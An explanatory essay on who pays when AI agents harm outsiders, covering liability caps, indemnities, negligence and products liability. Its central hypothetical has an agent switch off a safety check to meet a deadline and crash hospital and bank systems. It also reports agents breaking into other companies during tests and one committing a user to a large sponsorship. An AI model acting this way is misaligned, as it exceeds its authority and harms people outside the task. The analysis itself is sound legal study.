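# Third-party harm and the limits of liability for catastrophic AI agent errors

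## Why harm to outsiders escapes the price of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, logging in to services or making payments. Maarten Herbosch notes in the law-journal article *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that agents often work with little or no human oversight. Neither the firms that train them nor the businesses that use them can fully anticipate what they will do. An agent's mistake can harm people who never bought or used the agent. Lawyers and economists who study these accidents ask whether the firms behind the agent end up paying, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

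Suppose a developer, the firm that trains the AI model, licenses a maintenance agent to a small IT contractor. The contractor is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work. One of its clients runs a data centre, and the contractor tells the agent to clear a backlog of failed software updates there by morning. The agent switches off a safety check that is blocking the updates, installs them on every machine at once, and shuts down systems that several hospitals and banks depend on. The hospitals postpone operations and turn ambulances away, and the banks cannot process payments for days. The hospitals and banks have contracts with the data centre but none with the contractor or the developer, so they are outsiders (lawyers say third parties), as are their patients and depositors.

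This agent is reckless in the everyday sense that it takes a large risk with other people's property to finish a small job, but it does not aim to gain power. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns deliberate takeover instead. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for instance, examines the argument that agents far more intelligent than humans would plausibly seek power over humans as a means to their objectives, if those objectives were bad enough. A successful takeover would leave nobody to sue and no court to sue in, but after the accident at the data centre the courts still function and the developer still has money, so it makes sense to ask who pays. An agent can harm outsiders without seeking power, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

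### The commercial argument

Developers may fix such errors without legal pressure. A contractor whose agent wrecks servers loses clients and drops the agent, so the developer has to make better agents to keep its customers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they write that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect market forces to give developers and deployers enough incentive to prevent accidents in many cases, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps.

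Narayanan and Kapoor argue partly from how organizations adopt new technology. A business tries a system on work where mistakes do little harm before it trusts the system with anything important. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, someone shuts it down and redesigns it, long before anyone gives such a machine a consequential job. They also cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, by reputation the most careful of the four companies they compare, has the best safety record. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. They think the safety records helped cause the commercial results.

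The car cases are decent evidence, though for a narrower claim. A crash happens in public, nobody doubts whose car it was, and crashes are common enough for a record to build up within a few years. Even then, a regulator had to stop Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the limits and offer social media as a contrary example, where harms are very hard to trace to the product and market forces arguably did not bring revenue into line with social benefit. They also list industries in which firms competed by cutting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. They explain that the firms could push the costs of poor safety on to others and that consumers could not easily judge how safe a product was. Both reasons apply to the maintenance agent. A business would also be likely to try out a new agent in a setting like the contractor's office, because routine updates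 look like low-stakes work there, even though the serious harm from an error would fall on the hospital.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious version of the argument in an earlier post, *Want to win the AGI race?* He argued that no developer will be able to deploy a very powerful model across the economy without showing that the model will not break the law. Alignment, the work of making a system act as its developer and users intend, could therefore become the main constraint on sales. But most of the pressure in his account comes from governments, the press, employees and a frightened public, and rather little from buyers. One reader replied that companies will solve the safety problems that would block sales, and may then fool themselves into thinking a system is safe when it only appears to be.

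Commercial pressure had not produced reliable agents by early 2026. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues put 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs and scored them on twelve reliability measures taken from safety-critical engineering. They report in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* that, even without an adversary, agents behave inconsistently from run to run, break when the input changes slightly, cannot tell when they are likely to fail, and cause harms of wildly varying severity. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the study, they want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because it has lagged behind. Newer models may well do better, and customers will notice if they do. But the finding about severity is harder to reconcile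 with the argument that commercial pressure will fix the problem, because a customer who counts failures learns little about how badly each one harmed somebody else.

So the argument covers harm that the customer feels. If the agent gets one job in twenty wrong, or deletes the contractor's own files, the contractor complains or leaves, and the developer starts working on a fix. The argument does not cover the postponed operations, which cost the contractor nothing unless someone makes it pay for them.

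It also leaves out harm so rare that no customer has seen it. Suppose the developer has 10,000 customers, and each year there is a 1% chance that one of them sets off an accident like the one at the data centre. Each contractor then has about a one in a million chance of setting one off in a given year. A contractor could use the agent for a whole career, see only finished jobs, and sincerely recommend it to others. The developer sees all 10,000 customers but is hardly better placed, because it has about a 90% chance of going a decade without such an accident.

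When severe accidents are rare, managers as well as buyers face less pressure to take them into account. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, explains that when such accidents are frequent, a firm is less able to discount their cost as distant, and competing firms are less able to stay overconfident. AI catastrophes remain uncertain and in the future, so managers who underrate them can go on doing so for a long time.

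### Externalities

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction, and a firm internalizes that cost when it has to bear it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies the idea to AI in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A product that OpenAI sells may harm someone other than OpenAI or the customer who uses it, so the product's price does not reflect that risk.

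In the data-centre case, the licence fee has to cover the developer's computers, staff and profit, and the contractor compares it with a technician's wages. Neither amount includes the risk to people who need ambulances. The agent therefore looks cheaper than it is, so contractors use it for more jobs than they would if they saw the full cost, and the developer spends too little on making it safe. Deployers also have too little reason to check the agent's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a market in which firms invest too little in verification because private incentives favour speed and the risk in unverified work has no price. The contractor would have to pay an engineer every night to review the updates before they go out, and nearly all of the benefit would go to outsiders.

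Human technicians create externalities too. The main difference is that one mistake by an agent can spread further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses expected harm as the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the authority to act and the propagation, summed over everyone the action reaches. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but an agent keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. A tired technician might have ruined one server before noticing, while the agent could reach every machine in the building. A firm with a handful of employees can therefore cause a disaster that used to require a large firm.

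AI agents can also benefit outsiders. An article in Lawfare gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which may reduce accidents across society, a benefit their current users don't fully take into account. It warns against rules that discourage developers from making valuable tools. This is a fair point, but it supports subsidizing useful agents better than it supports forgiving the harm they cause. A subsidy would encourage developers to supply more of these agents and still leave them a reason to be careful, while a discount on damages would be worth most to the developers whose agents do the most damage.

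### How the law sends the bill

Tort law is the main legal means of making a firm bear such a cost. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for damages. Car crashes, medical malpractice and defective products all lead to tort claims. Courts normally award compensatory damages, a sum that makes up the victim's loss. In theory, the money leaves her as well off as if she had never been injured.

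Most accident claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A hospital suing over the shutdown would have to identify something the developer or the contractor should have done and show that it would have prevented the harm. Strict liability covers harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. US courts apply it to a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, and Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages even if it had tested the agent as well as anyone knew how.

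A judgment against a company is worth only what the company can pay. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts. If the damages exceed the developer's assets and insurance, those harmed ordinarily cannot collect the rest from its investors.

All of this works on a firm's behaviour before any accident happens, through what the firm expects to pay. A developer that expected to pay for the whole of the harm would add that cost to the licence fee, where the contractor would see it, and would spend money on safety wherever safety was cheaper than damages. How far real developers are from that position depends on four quantities:

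$$\text{expected payment} = p \times q \times \min(h, A)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of the accident in a given year, $q$ is the chance that the victims sue and win, $h$ is the harm in dollars, and $A$ is the most the firm can pay out of its assets and insurance. The term $\min(h, A)$ is the smaller of $h$ and $A$, because victims cannot collect more than the firm can pay.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm, the victims have a 50% chance of winning their case, and the developer can pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. The developer's expected payment is 1% × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 million a year. The developer therefore bears a tenth of the expected harm, and outsiders bear the rest. Both amounts are proportional to the chance of an accident, so making an accident less likely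 reduces the expected harm without changing how it is split.

The gap distorts some safety decisions more than others. Suppose an engineer at the developer proposes a testing programme that would halve the chance of the accident. It would spare outsiders an expected $500 million a year and save the firm $50 million, so the firm has no financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year on it. Suppose she instead proposes a limit on how many machines the agent can update at once, which would halve the harm to $50 billion. Outsiders again gain $500 million a year, but the firm saves nothing, because $50 billion is still more than it could ever pay. Weil makes the same point about a company whose AI system kills a million people. The damages bankrupt the company, and past that point it has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident gets. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof,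 and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that large firms can be judgment-proof too.

The gap between expected harm and expected payment is far wider for the contractor. It has about a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the accident each year, so its use of the agent creates an expected harm of $100,000 a year. If it can pay $2 million, and the victims again have an even chance of winning, its expected payment is one dollar a year. The article in Lawfare argues that users should stay accountable for how they use imperfect tools, and gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis of the symptoms. That seems right for a doctor, whose errors usually harm one patient at a time and who can insure against that harm. But accountability will not make this contractor careful about the hospitals, because it expects to pay so little.

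The formula leaves out other reasons for firms to avoid disasters. Firms also lose customers and staff afterward, regulators can shut them down, and many managers would be appalled to hurt anyone, regardless of what the firm would have to pay. The formula also assumes that all victims have the same chance in court. Finally, it uses the true value of $p$, while a firm acts on its own guess. Managers who put the chance at 0.1% will plan for a payment of $10 million a year.

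$q$ depends on contracts, which determine which claims the developer, the contractor and their clients can still bring against one another, and on tort law, which determines whether a hospital or a patient can bring a claim at all. $A$ depends on solvency and insurance. If every victim were certain to win but the developer could still pay only $20 billion, its expected payment would rise from $100 million to $200 million a year. If it could pay the full $100 billion but victims still won only half the time, the expected payment would be $500 million a year. It would reach the full $1 billion only with both changes.

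## What contracts between developers, businesses and users can and cannot settle

The IT contractor has to accept the developer's standard terms before it can run the maintenance agent, and those terms fix how much either company can claim from the other after an accident. The largest developers use broadly similar terms, which promise very little about how well the product works and limit what the developer will pay if it fails.

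### What the terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are a fairly typical example. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and does not warrant that their output is accurate or complete. It excludes liability for indirect losses, including a customer's lost profits and lost data. The terms cap damages for any other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This cap covers claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, and it also limits what the customer owes if Anthropic sues. Customers must decide whether a person should review the output, and they are responsible for all activity under their accounts.

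An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liabilities. Anthropic and its customers each give one, and the cap applies to neither. Anthropic covers paying customers against claims that its models infringe intellectual property. Customers cover Anthropic against third-party claims that relate to their inputs, meaning anything they submit, or to uses that Anthropic prohibits. If the maintenance agent ran on an Anthropic model, the instruction to clear the backlog by morning would be an input, and Anthropic's lawyers could argue that a hospital's lawsuit relates to it. The customer's promise does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, but these exceptions do not include ordinary carelessness.

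OpenAI's business customers can likewise recover no more than they paid in the past year, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The January 2026 edition, as quoted by ConductAtlas, makes an exception for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. The November 2023 edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to any application they built on its models, even if they had followed its rules. ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI added a clause about agents in September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers are responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, including the payments they make. Customers must also set appropriate limits and supervise the agents as closely as the possible consequences require.

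Google changed its cloud terms in October 2026 to bar customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. If maintaining servers that hospitals depend on counts as high-risk, a contractor that used Google's agent for the job would break its agreement. Under a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, business users must also defend and indemnify Google against certain claims over their content or their use of its services.

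Meta's terms are the most sweeping. Under its Commercial Terms, effective from 30 October 2026, business customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and the resulting content, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (November 2026) reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents, which it does not name, now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, and the wording matches Meta's. Separate terms require customers to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of its Business Agents, which can answer a company's customers on WhatsApp. If such an agent misstates a refund policy, the business may face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

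Consumer terms also place risk on the user. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties* quotes a clause requiring them to indemnify the company for losses related to their breach of its terms. Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents that act for consumers, surveyed four consumer AI services, including products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that paying for a subscription made no material difference to who carries the risk.

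Many deployers get their agents from another company, which packages the developer's model into a product and adds its own terms. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes the software company Docker, which disclaims liability for an agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable." The bank Chase holds customers responsible for an agent's errors even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it."

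### Why the terms do not bind outsiders

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The contractor can give up its own right to claim more than a year's fees from the developer, but it cannot give up the hospital's rights. A contract can benefit people who did not sign it. OpenAI, for instance, names its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors as intended beneficiaries of one section of its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *$100 aggregate liability cap* (2026). But a contract cannot take a legal claim away from someone who did not sign it, so neither the cap nor the disclaimers affect a claim that a hospital or a patient has in tort.

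This is less clear when the outsider is also a customer. According to ConductAtlas, the March 2024 edition of Meta's terms caps the company's liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. The cap covers liability relating to "any access or use of the Meta Products", which is not limited to the customer's own use. Many hospitals have a Facebook page and have therefore accepted Meta's terms. If another firm's Meta agent harmed one of these hospitals, Meta could at least argue that the cap applied. A court might well refuse to apply an agreement about a Facebook page so broadly, but developers will be able to try the argument more often as more people and businesses accept terms from the same few companies.

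In principle, outsiders could protect themselves with contracts of their own. The economist Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's legal rights were clear, the people affected by a harmful activity would agree on whatever precautions were worth taking, whoever the law made liable. Suppose a $600 fence would stop a rancher's cattle from trampling $1,000 of a farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable for the crops, he builds the fence to avoid paying for them. If he is not liable, the farmer pays for the fence.

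Suppose that limiting how many machines the agent can update at once would cost the developer $1 million a year and spare 1,000 hospitals, banks and other businesses a combined $3 million a year in expected harm. Each business would gain an average of $3,000 a year, so together they could pay for the limit. But a hospital would first have to find out that the contractor exists, which agent it uses and who trained the model. Legal fees could use up the $3,000 before the end of the first phone call with the developer. The hospital would also do better to let the other 999 businesses pay, since the limit would protect it anyway. Patients cannot negotiate at all, because nobody knows in advance who will need an ambulance when the servers go down.

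The hospitals have a contract with the data centre. They could demand full compensation for shutdowns, the data centre could demand the same from the contractor, and the contractor could demand it from the developer. The developer would then bear the cost, if every company in the chain had the bargaining power to insist. A small IT contractor has no such power over a frontier developer, so it accepts the standard terms, which cap the developer's liability.

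### Who pays for a $200 million accident

In a smaller version of the accident, outsiders lose $200 million. The developer could afford to pay the full loss, but the contractor has only $2 million, including its insurance. The contractor paid the developer $100,000 in fees over the past year, so it can claim at most $100,000 from the developer.

| | Contractor pays | Developer pays | Outsiders receive |
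|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders sue only the contractor | $2 million | at most $0.1 million | at most $2.1 million |
| They also win against the developer, and each defendant owes the full sum | $2 million | $198 million | $200 million |
| They also win against the developer, and each defendant owes half | $2 million | $100 million | $102 million |
| Each defendant owes half, and the contractor has indemnified the developer | $2 million | $99 million | $101 million |

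The contractor is the obvious company to sue. As Dickinson Wright explains, a leading statement of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the contractor cannot blame the software. If the outsiders sue nobody else, they win $200 million, collect $2 million and leave the contractor bankrupt. A bankruptcy trustee, who collects what others owe the contractor, can then bring the contractor's claim against the developer. That claim is worth at most $100,000, and may be worth nothing if a court classes damages owed to outsiders as an indirect loss.

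Without the cap and the exclusion, the trustee might have recovered most of the $200 million from the developer if it could show that the developer had broken a duty to the contractor. The money would have gone to the contractor's creditors, mostly the hospitals and banks. The cap can therefore cost outsiders almost $198 million even though it does not bind them.

If the outsiders also win against the developer, the cap no longer matters. How much they collect then depends largely on how the court divides the debt. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the full amount and the outsiders can collect from whichever one has money, so the developer covers what the contractor cannot. In other cases, each defendant owes only a share based on its part in the harm. With an equal split, the outsiders lose $98 million because the contractor cannot pay its half.

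An indemnity from the contractor changes little, because it is worth only what the contractor can pay. Under joint and several liability, the developer might pay the outsiders the full $200 million and then claim on the indemnity, but it would recover at most $2 million and lose at least $198 million. With equal shares, the contractor owes $100 million to the outsiders and, under the indemnity, another $100 million to the developer. If the outsiders and the developer divide the contractor's $2 million evenly, the developer gets $1 million that would otherwise have gone to the outsiders.

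The indemnity would be worth far more to the developer if a large bank had deployed the agent, because the bank could repay everything the court ordered the developer to pay. Outsiders would still receive their money, but the developer would bear none of the cost. The bank would then have a strong reason to want a safer agent but could not retrain the model, although a customer that size could threaten to leave.

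Clauses about supervision can also affect the outsiders' case against the developer. A developer accused of negligence will argue that it reasonably expected the contractor to check the agent's work, and will cite the signed terms as evidence. The court doesn't have to accept this argument, but doing so may reduce the developer's share of the blame and move more of the debt to a contractor that has already run out of money.

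### Whether developers push liability downstream

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thinks contracts that shift responsibility are a large part of the problem. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) claims that developers routinely use contracts with other businesses to disclaim responsibility and push it onto smaller companies "who have little ability to test or fix the underlying model." The institute has drafted model bills that would void such contracts, including the one in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

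The institute is right about the disclaimers, but its claim about developers pushing responsibility onto others is truer of some developers than others. A liability cap leaves the deployer with a loss it cannot pass back to the developer, but only an indemnity makes the deployer pay for the developer's own liability to third parties. According to National Law Review, Meta requires customers to indemnify it against claims arising from their use of Business Agents. Anthropic requires an indemnity only for claims related to inputs or prohibited uses. How much narrower that is depends on how courts read "inputs".

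Contracts also move some liability from customers to developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against intellectual property claims, presumably because those claims worried buyers enough to affect sales. A contractor with $2 million could pay only 1% of a $200 million claim from hospitals, so it has much less reason to bargain for protection against one. The customers who could do the most harm relative to their assets are therefore unlikely to ask for the clause that would help outsiders most.

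Developers can reply that deployers control what matters. OpenAI points out in its terms that the customer chooses what access, authority and instructions to give an agent. In the example, the contractor gave the agent access to every machine, set a deadline of the next morning and had nobody watch it. The developer may not have known that a hospital was involved. If the contractor could pass the entire cost back to the developer, it would have less reason to take care next time.

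That is a good argument for making the contractor pay something, but it does not justify clauses as broad as some of these. Docker and Chase put the risk on the customer even when an agent acts outside its authority, when the customer's control has already failed. The contractor never told the agent to switch off a safety check. It could have denied the agent permission to do so, had it thought of it, but only the developer could train an agent that would leave the check alone. The Future of Life Institute somewhat understates what deployers can test, since the contractor could have tried the agent on spare servers first, but a few weeks of trials would probably not have revealed an error this rare.

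Caps also keep prices down. A developer may license the same model to a copywriter and a data-centre contractor without knowing which is which, and with unlimited liability it would have to charge both for the contractor's risk. Suppose each contractor has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing the $200 million accident. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so a developer that had to pay for it would raise the $100,000 fee by about a fifth. The cap is a sensible trade for the contractor's own losses, because the contractor knows what a shutdown would cost its business and can buy insurance or accept the risk in return for a lower fee. The contractor's fee is also lower because the developer doesn't have to cover the hospitals' losses, but the hospitals bear that risk.

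### When courts set the terms aside

The law restricts how far developers can limit their liability, even to their own customers. Anthropic applies its cap only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", and for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, that law is California's. A California statute prevents anyone from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) concerned a girl with developmental disabilities who drowned at a summer camp run by the city after her mother had signed a release. The state's supreme court held that such a release generally cannot excuse gross negligence either, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care.

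Judges are more willing to enforce a liability cap between two businesses than a waiver a parent signed for a child's camp. Still, a business customer that has suffered a large loss has good reason to allege gross negligence to get around the cap. Delta Air Lines did this when it sued the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update. OpenAI's contract with business customers makes an exception to its cap for gross negligence. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, so its customers would have to rely on the general law.

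A court can also refuse to enforce a term it finds unconscionable. In California, this usually requires both an unfair bargaining process and an unreasonably harsh result. Meta's customers could make a decent case about the process, because the National Law Review reports that nobody negotiates the terms and that a business that disagrees must stop using Meta's products commercially. Harshness is harder for a business to prove, but not impossible. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce a warranty disclaimer and an exclusion of indirect losses against a farming company that had bought tomato-sorting equipment. Consumers have stronger protection in the EU, where unfair contract terms do not bind them and manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit their liability to people injured by defective products.

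These rules can help outsiders indirectly. If the developer in the $200 million accident had been grossly negligent, the contractor's bankruptcy trustee could ask a court to set the cap aside and might recover far more than $100,000 for the hospitals and banks. But the trustee would have to show that the developer fell far below ordinary care, and a developer that had tested its agent about as well as its competitors would probably keep its cap.

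## When an injured outsider can sue

Suppose one of the ambulances turned away during the data-centre shutdown is carrying a woman who has had a stroke. She reaches another hospital forty minutes later and never recovers the full use of her right arm. She has no contract with the contractor or the developer, so no liability cap binds her, but she still needs a legal basis for suing. For someone in her position, that is usually negligence, which Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

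An injured outsider has to prove five things, each as more likely than not: the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach in fact caused her injury, the injury was a foreseeable result, and she suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates.

### Duty to a stranger

Courts once held that a manufacturer generally owed care only to its own customers. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), after a wheel collapsed on a car whose owner had bought it from a dealer. A firm whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury now generally owes reasonable care to the people it endangers, so the patient should have little trouble establishing that duty.

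The duty is much narrower when nobody is physically hurt. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law protects people against financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. He imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer after its developer's carelessness causes it to malfunction. The consumer could sue a human seller for fraud to recover the money. But a program is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, and its developer has only been careless about a stranger's finances. The consumer therefore has nobody to sue, which Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black-hole problem.

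He proposes widening the duty of care so that developers would have to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. The consumer would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but she would no longer lose just because her injury was financial.

This would not obviously help the banks in the data-centre case, because a human technician who skipped a safety check to meet a deadline would be doing the job badly but probably not committing a crime. Ramakrishnan also suggests a version of the duty that might help the banks, covering behaviour that defies the clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties. A bank could fairly say it expected a maintenance agent to leave safety checks on, but so could thousands of other businesses after the same shutdown, and courts have long worried about claims on that scale.

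### Breach

Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability $P$ of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

The limit on how many machines the agent can update at once would cost the developer $1 million a year and spare outsiders $3 million a year in expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is careless under Hand's formula. The formula counts the whole loss, including any part that the developer could never pay. A developer cannot excuse itself simply by showing that its competitors are no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had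 no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, even though most of the industry did without them.

The difficulty with an AI agent is proof. In ordinary software an expert can often point to the faulty line of code, but nobody wrote a line telling the maintenance agent to switch off the safety check, so the patient has to argue about how the developer trained and tested its model. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files, and she needs experts to make sense of it. Ramakrishnan expects that a victim of egregious behaviour would usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but he worries that the expense and uncertainty would lower the settlement she could get or stop her from suing.

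Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine. Courts already use a similar rule for accidents like the one in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. Barrels rarely fall unless someone has been careless, so a jury may infer carelessness from the fall. Under this doctrine, a plaintiff who showed that an agent had plainly malfunctioned could go to the jury with no other evidence of breach. In a more aggressive version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful.

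An agent's malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness than a barrel falling from a warehouse. A competent warehouse can keep its barrels inside, whereas even the best developers were selling unreliable agents in early 2026. The milder version allows for this, because the developer can show the jury its testing records. The aggressive version would make a developer pay whenever it could not prove it had been careful. If juries refused to believe that a careful firm could have built such an agent, the result would be close to strict liability.

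The case against the contractor is much simpler, because it left the agent unsupervised. But it has only $2 million.

### Factual cause

The patient must next show that she would have escaped injury if the defendant had been careful. A neurologist can say whether an earlier arrival would have saved the use of her arm, but it is harder to say whether a more careful developer would have prevented the shutdown.

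Suppose the developer carelessly left out a testing programme that would have halved the chance of the accident. There is then an even chance that the programme would have prevented this particular accident, which falls just short of "more likely than not". In general, a claim based on a missing precaution should succeed only if the precaution would have removed more than half of the risk. A developer could therefore skip a worthwhile precaution that removes 40% of the risk and owe nothing. If it skipped two such precautions, which together would have removed 64% of the risk (assuming that they work independently), the patient could win by suing over both. The developer's lawyers will certainly raise the point, although juries do not calculate like this and courts sometimes relax the rule when the defendant's own carelessness has made proof impossible.

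Investigators cannot settle the matter just by rerunning the agent, because it may behave differently. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts rely mainly on the log of the interaction between user and agent, and look for the point where the agent left its assigned task. At the data centre, the log would show when the agent switched off the safety check. Experts would have to judge whether a better-trained agent would have left the check on.

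### Foreseeability and damage

A defendant is generally liable only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless, a limit called proximate cause. Yao argues that AI agents make this limit hard to apply. A developer cannot predict a particular error, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will choose. An injured patient would therefore lose if a court required someone to have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

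Courts usually ask instead whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Yao discusses an argument by the legal scholar Anat Lior that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody can foresee a specific one. That seems right here, because a developer that trains agents to finish tasks can surely foresee that one of them will get around an obstacle it should have respected, and everyone knows that hospitals depend on computers. The Indian Express notes that breaches by AI agents could become easier to call foreseeable as they become more frequent, so the first victims of a new kind of accident have the hardest case.

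Yao accepts Lior's point but thinks it leaves courts with the harder job of dividing the blame. Meta, for example, said that one of its models hacked another company during security testing because Irregular, the outside firm running the evaluation, had mistakenly given the model internet access. The victim could sue both Meta and Irregular, and each could blame the other.

The last element is damage. The patient's injured arm, medical bills and lost wages all count. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses like the banks'.

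### Blaming the agent

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule, which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

A defendant can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury, that it could not have foreseen the injury, or that someone else shares the blame. Defendants will use much of the evidence about the agent's independence to support these arguments. A developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it can argue that no careful developer would have expected an agent to do such a thing. Yao adds that the law is unsettled on how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

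Section 1714.46 also removes a defence without creating a new claim, so the patient still has to prove all five elements. Some claims require her to prove that somebody intended the harm. The section doesn't change that requirement, so a developer can still argue that nobody did.

### Products liability

A company that sells a defective product can owe damages to anyone the defect injures, including bystanders, and for some defects the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The patient could sue on this basis only if the model, or the agent built on it, is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge let product claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before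 an appeals court could consider the question.

Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI in Florida over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. In October 2026, the company told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

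A victory for the plaintiffs would be of limited help to future victims. Many US courts judge a product's design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so the patient would still have to argue about training and testing. Ramakrishnan also points out that products liability depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover models used only internally by their developers, stolen models, or many of the models released for anyone to download.

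### The deployer's responsibility for its tools

US agency law treats an AI agent as the contractor's tool, so the contractor is liable if it used the agent carelessly. Employers face a stricter rule, vicarious liability, under which they pay for torts their employees commit at work even if they chose and supervised them well. Some scholars want to extend this rule to AI agents, but Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual problems. An employer is liable because its employee has committed a tort, and an AI agent cannot commit one. A court would have to treat the agent as if it could, and then decide whether to compare it with a careful technician or with other AI agents.

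Yao borrows from employment law more selectively. When a user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao would have courts ask who controlled the work, as they do with independent contractors. When the agent departs from the task, Yao compares it to an employee on a personal errand, for which the employer is usually not liable, and looks to the developer's product liability instead. The two situations can be hard to tell apart. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized it to approach the organizers but had not agreed to spend the money.

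The contractor at the data centre could argue that the agent was already drifting when it switched off the safety check. The patient would benefit if this shifted liability to a developer with plenty of money. But if the court accepted the argument and then decided that the model was not a product, she would be left with two negligence claims, one against a contractor that cannot pay much.

### Hacking laws and intent

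If an agent breaks into a computer, its developer may also face a claim under a hacking statute such as the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act lets a victim sue for the cost of investigating and repairing a breach once the victim's losses reach $5,000, so it can compensate financial losses that negligence law leaves out. But the victim has to show intent. According to The Indian Express, several law firms have told clients that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program carries out an intrusion that no human directed.

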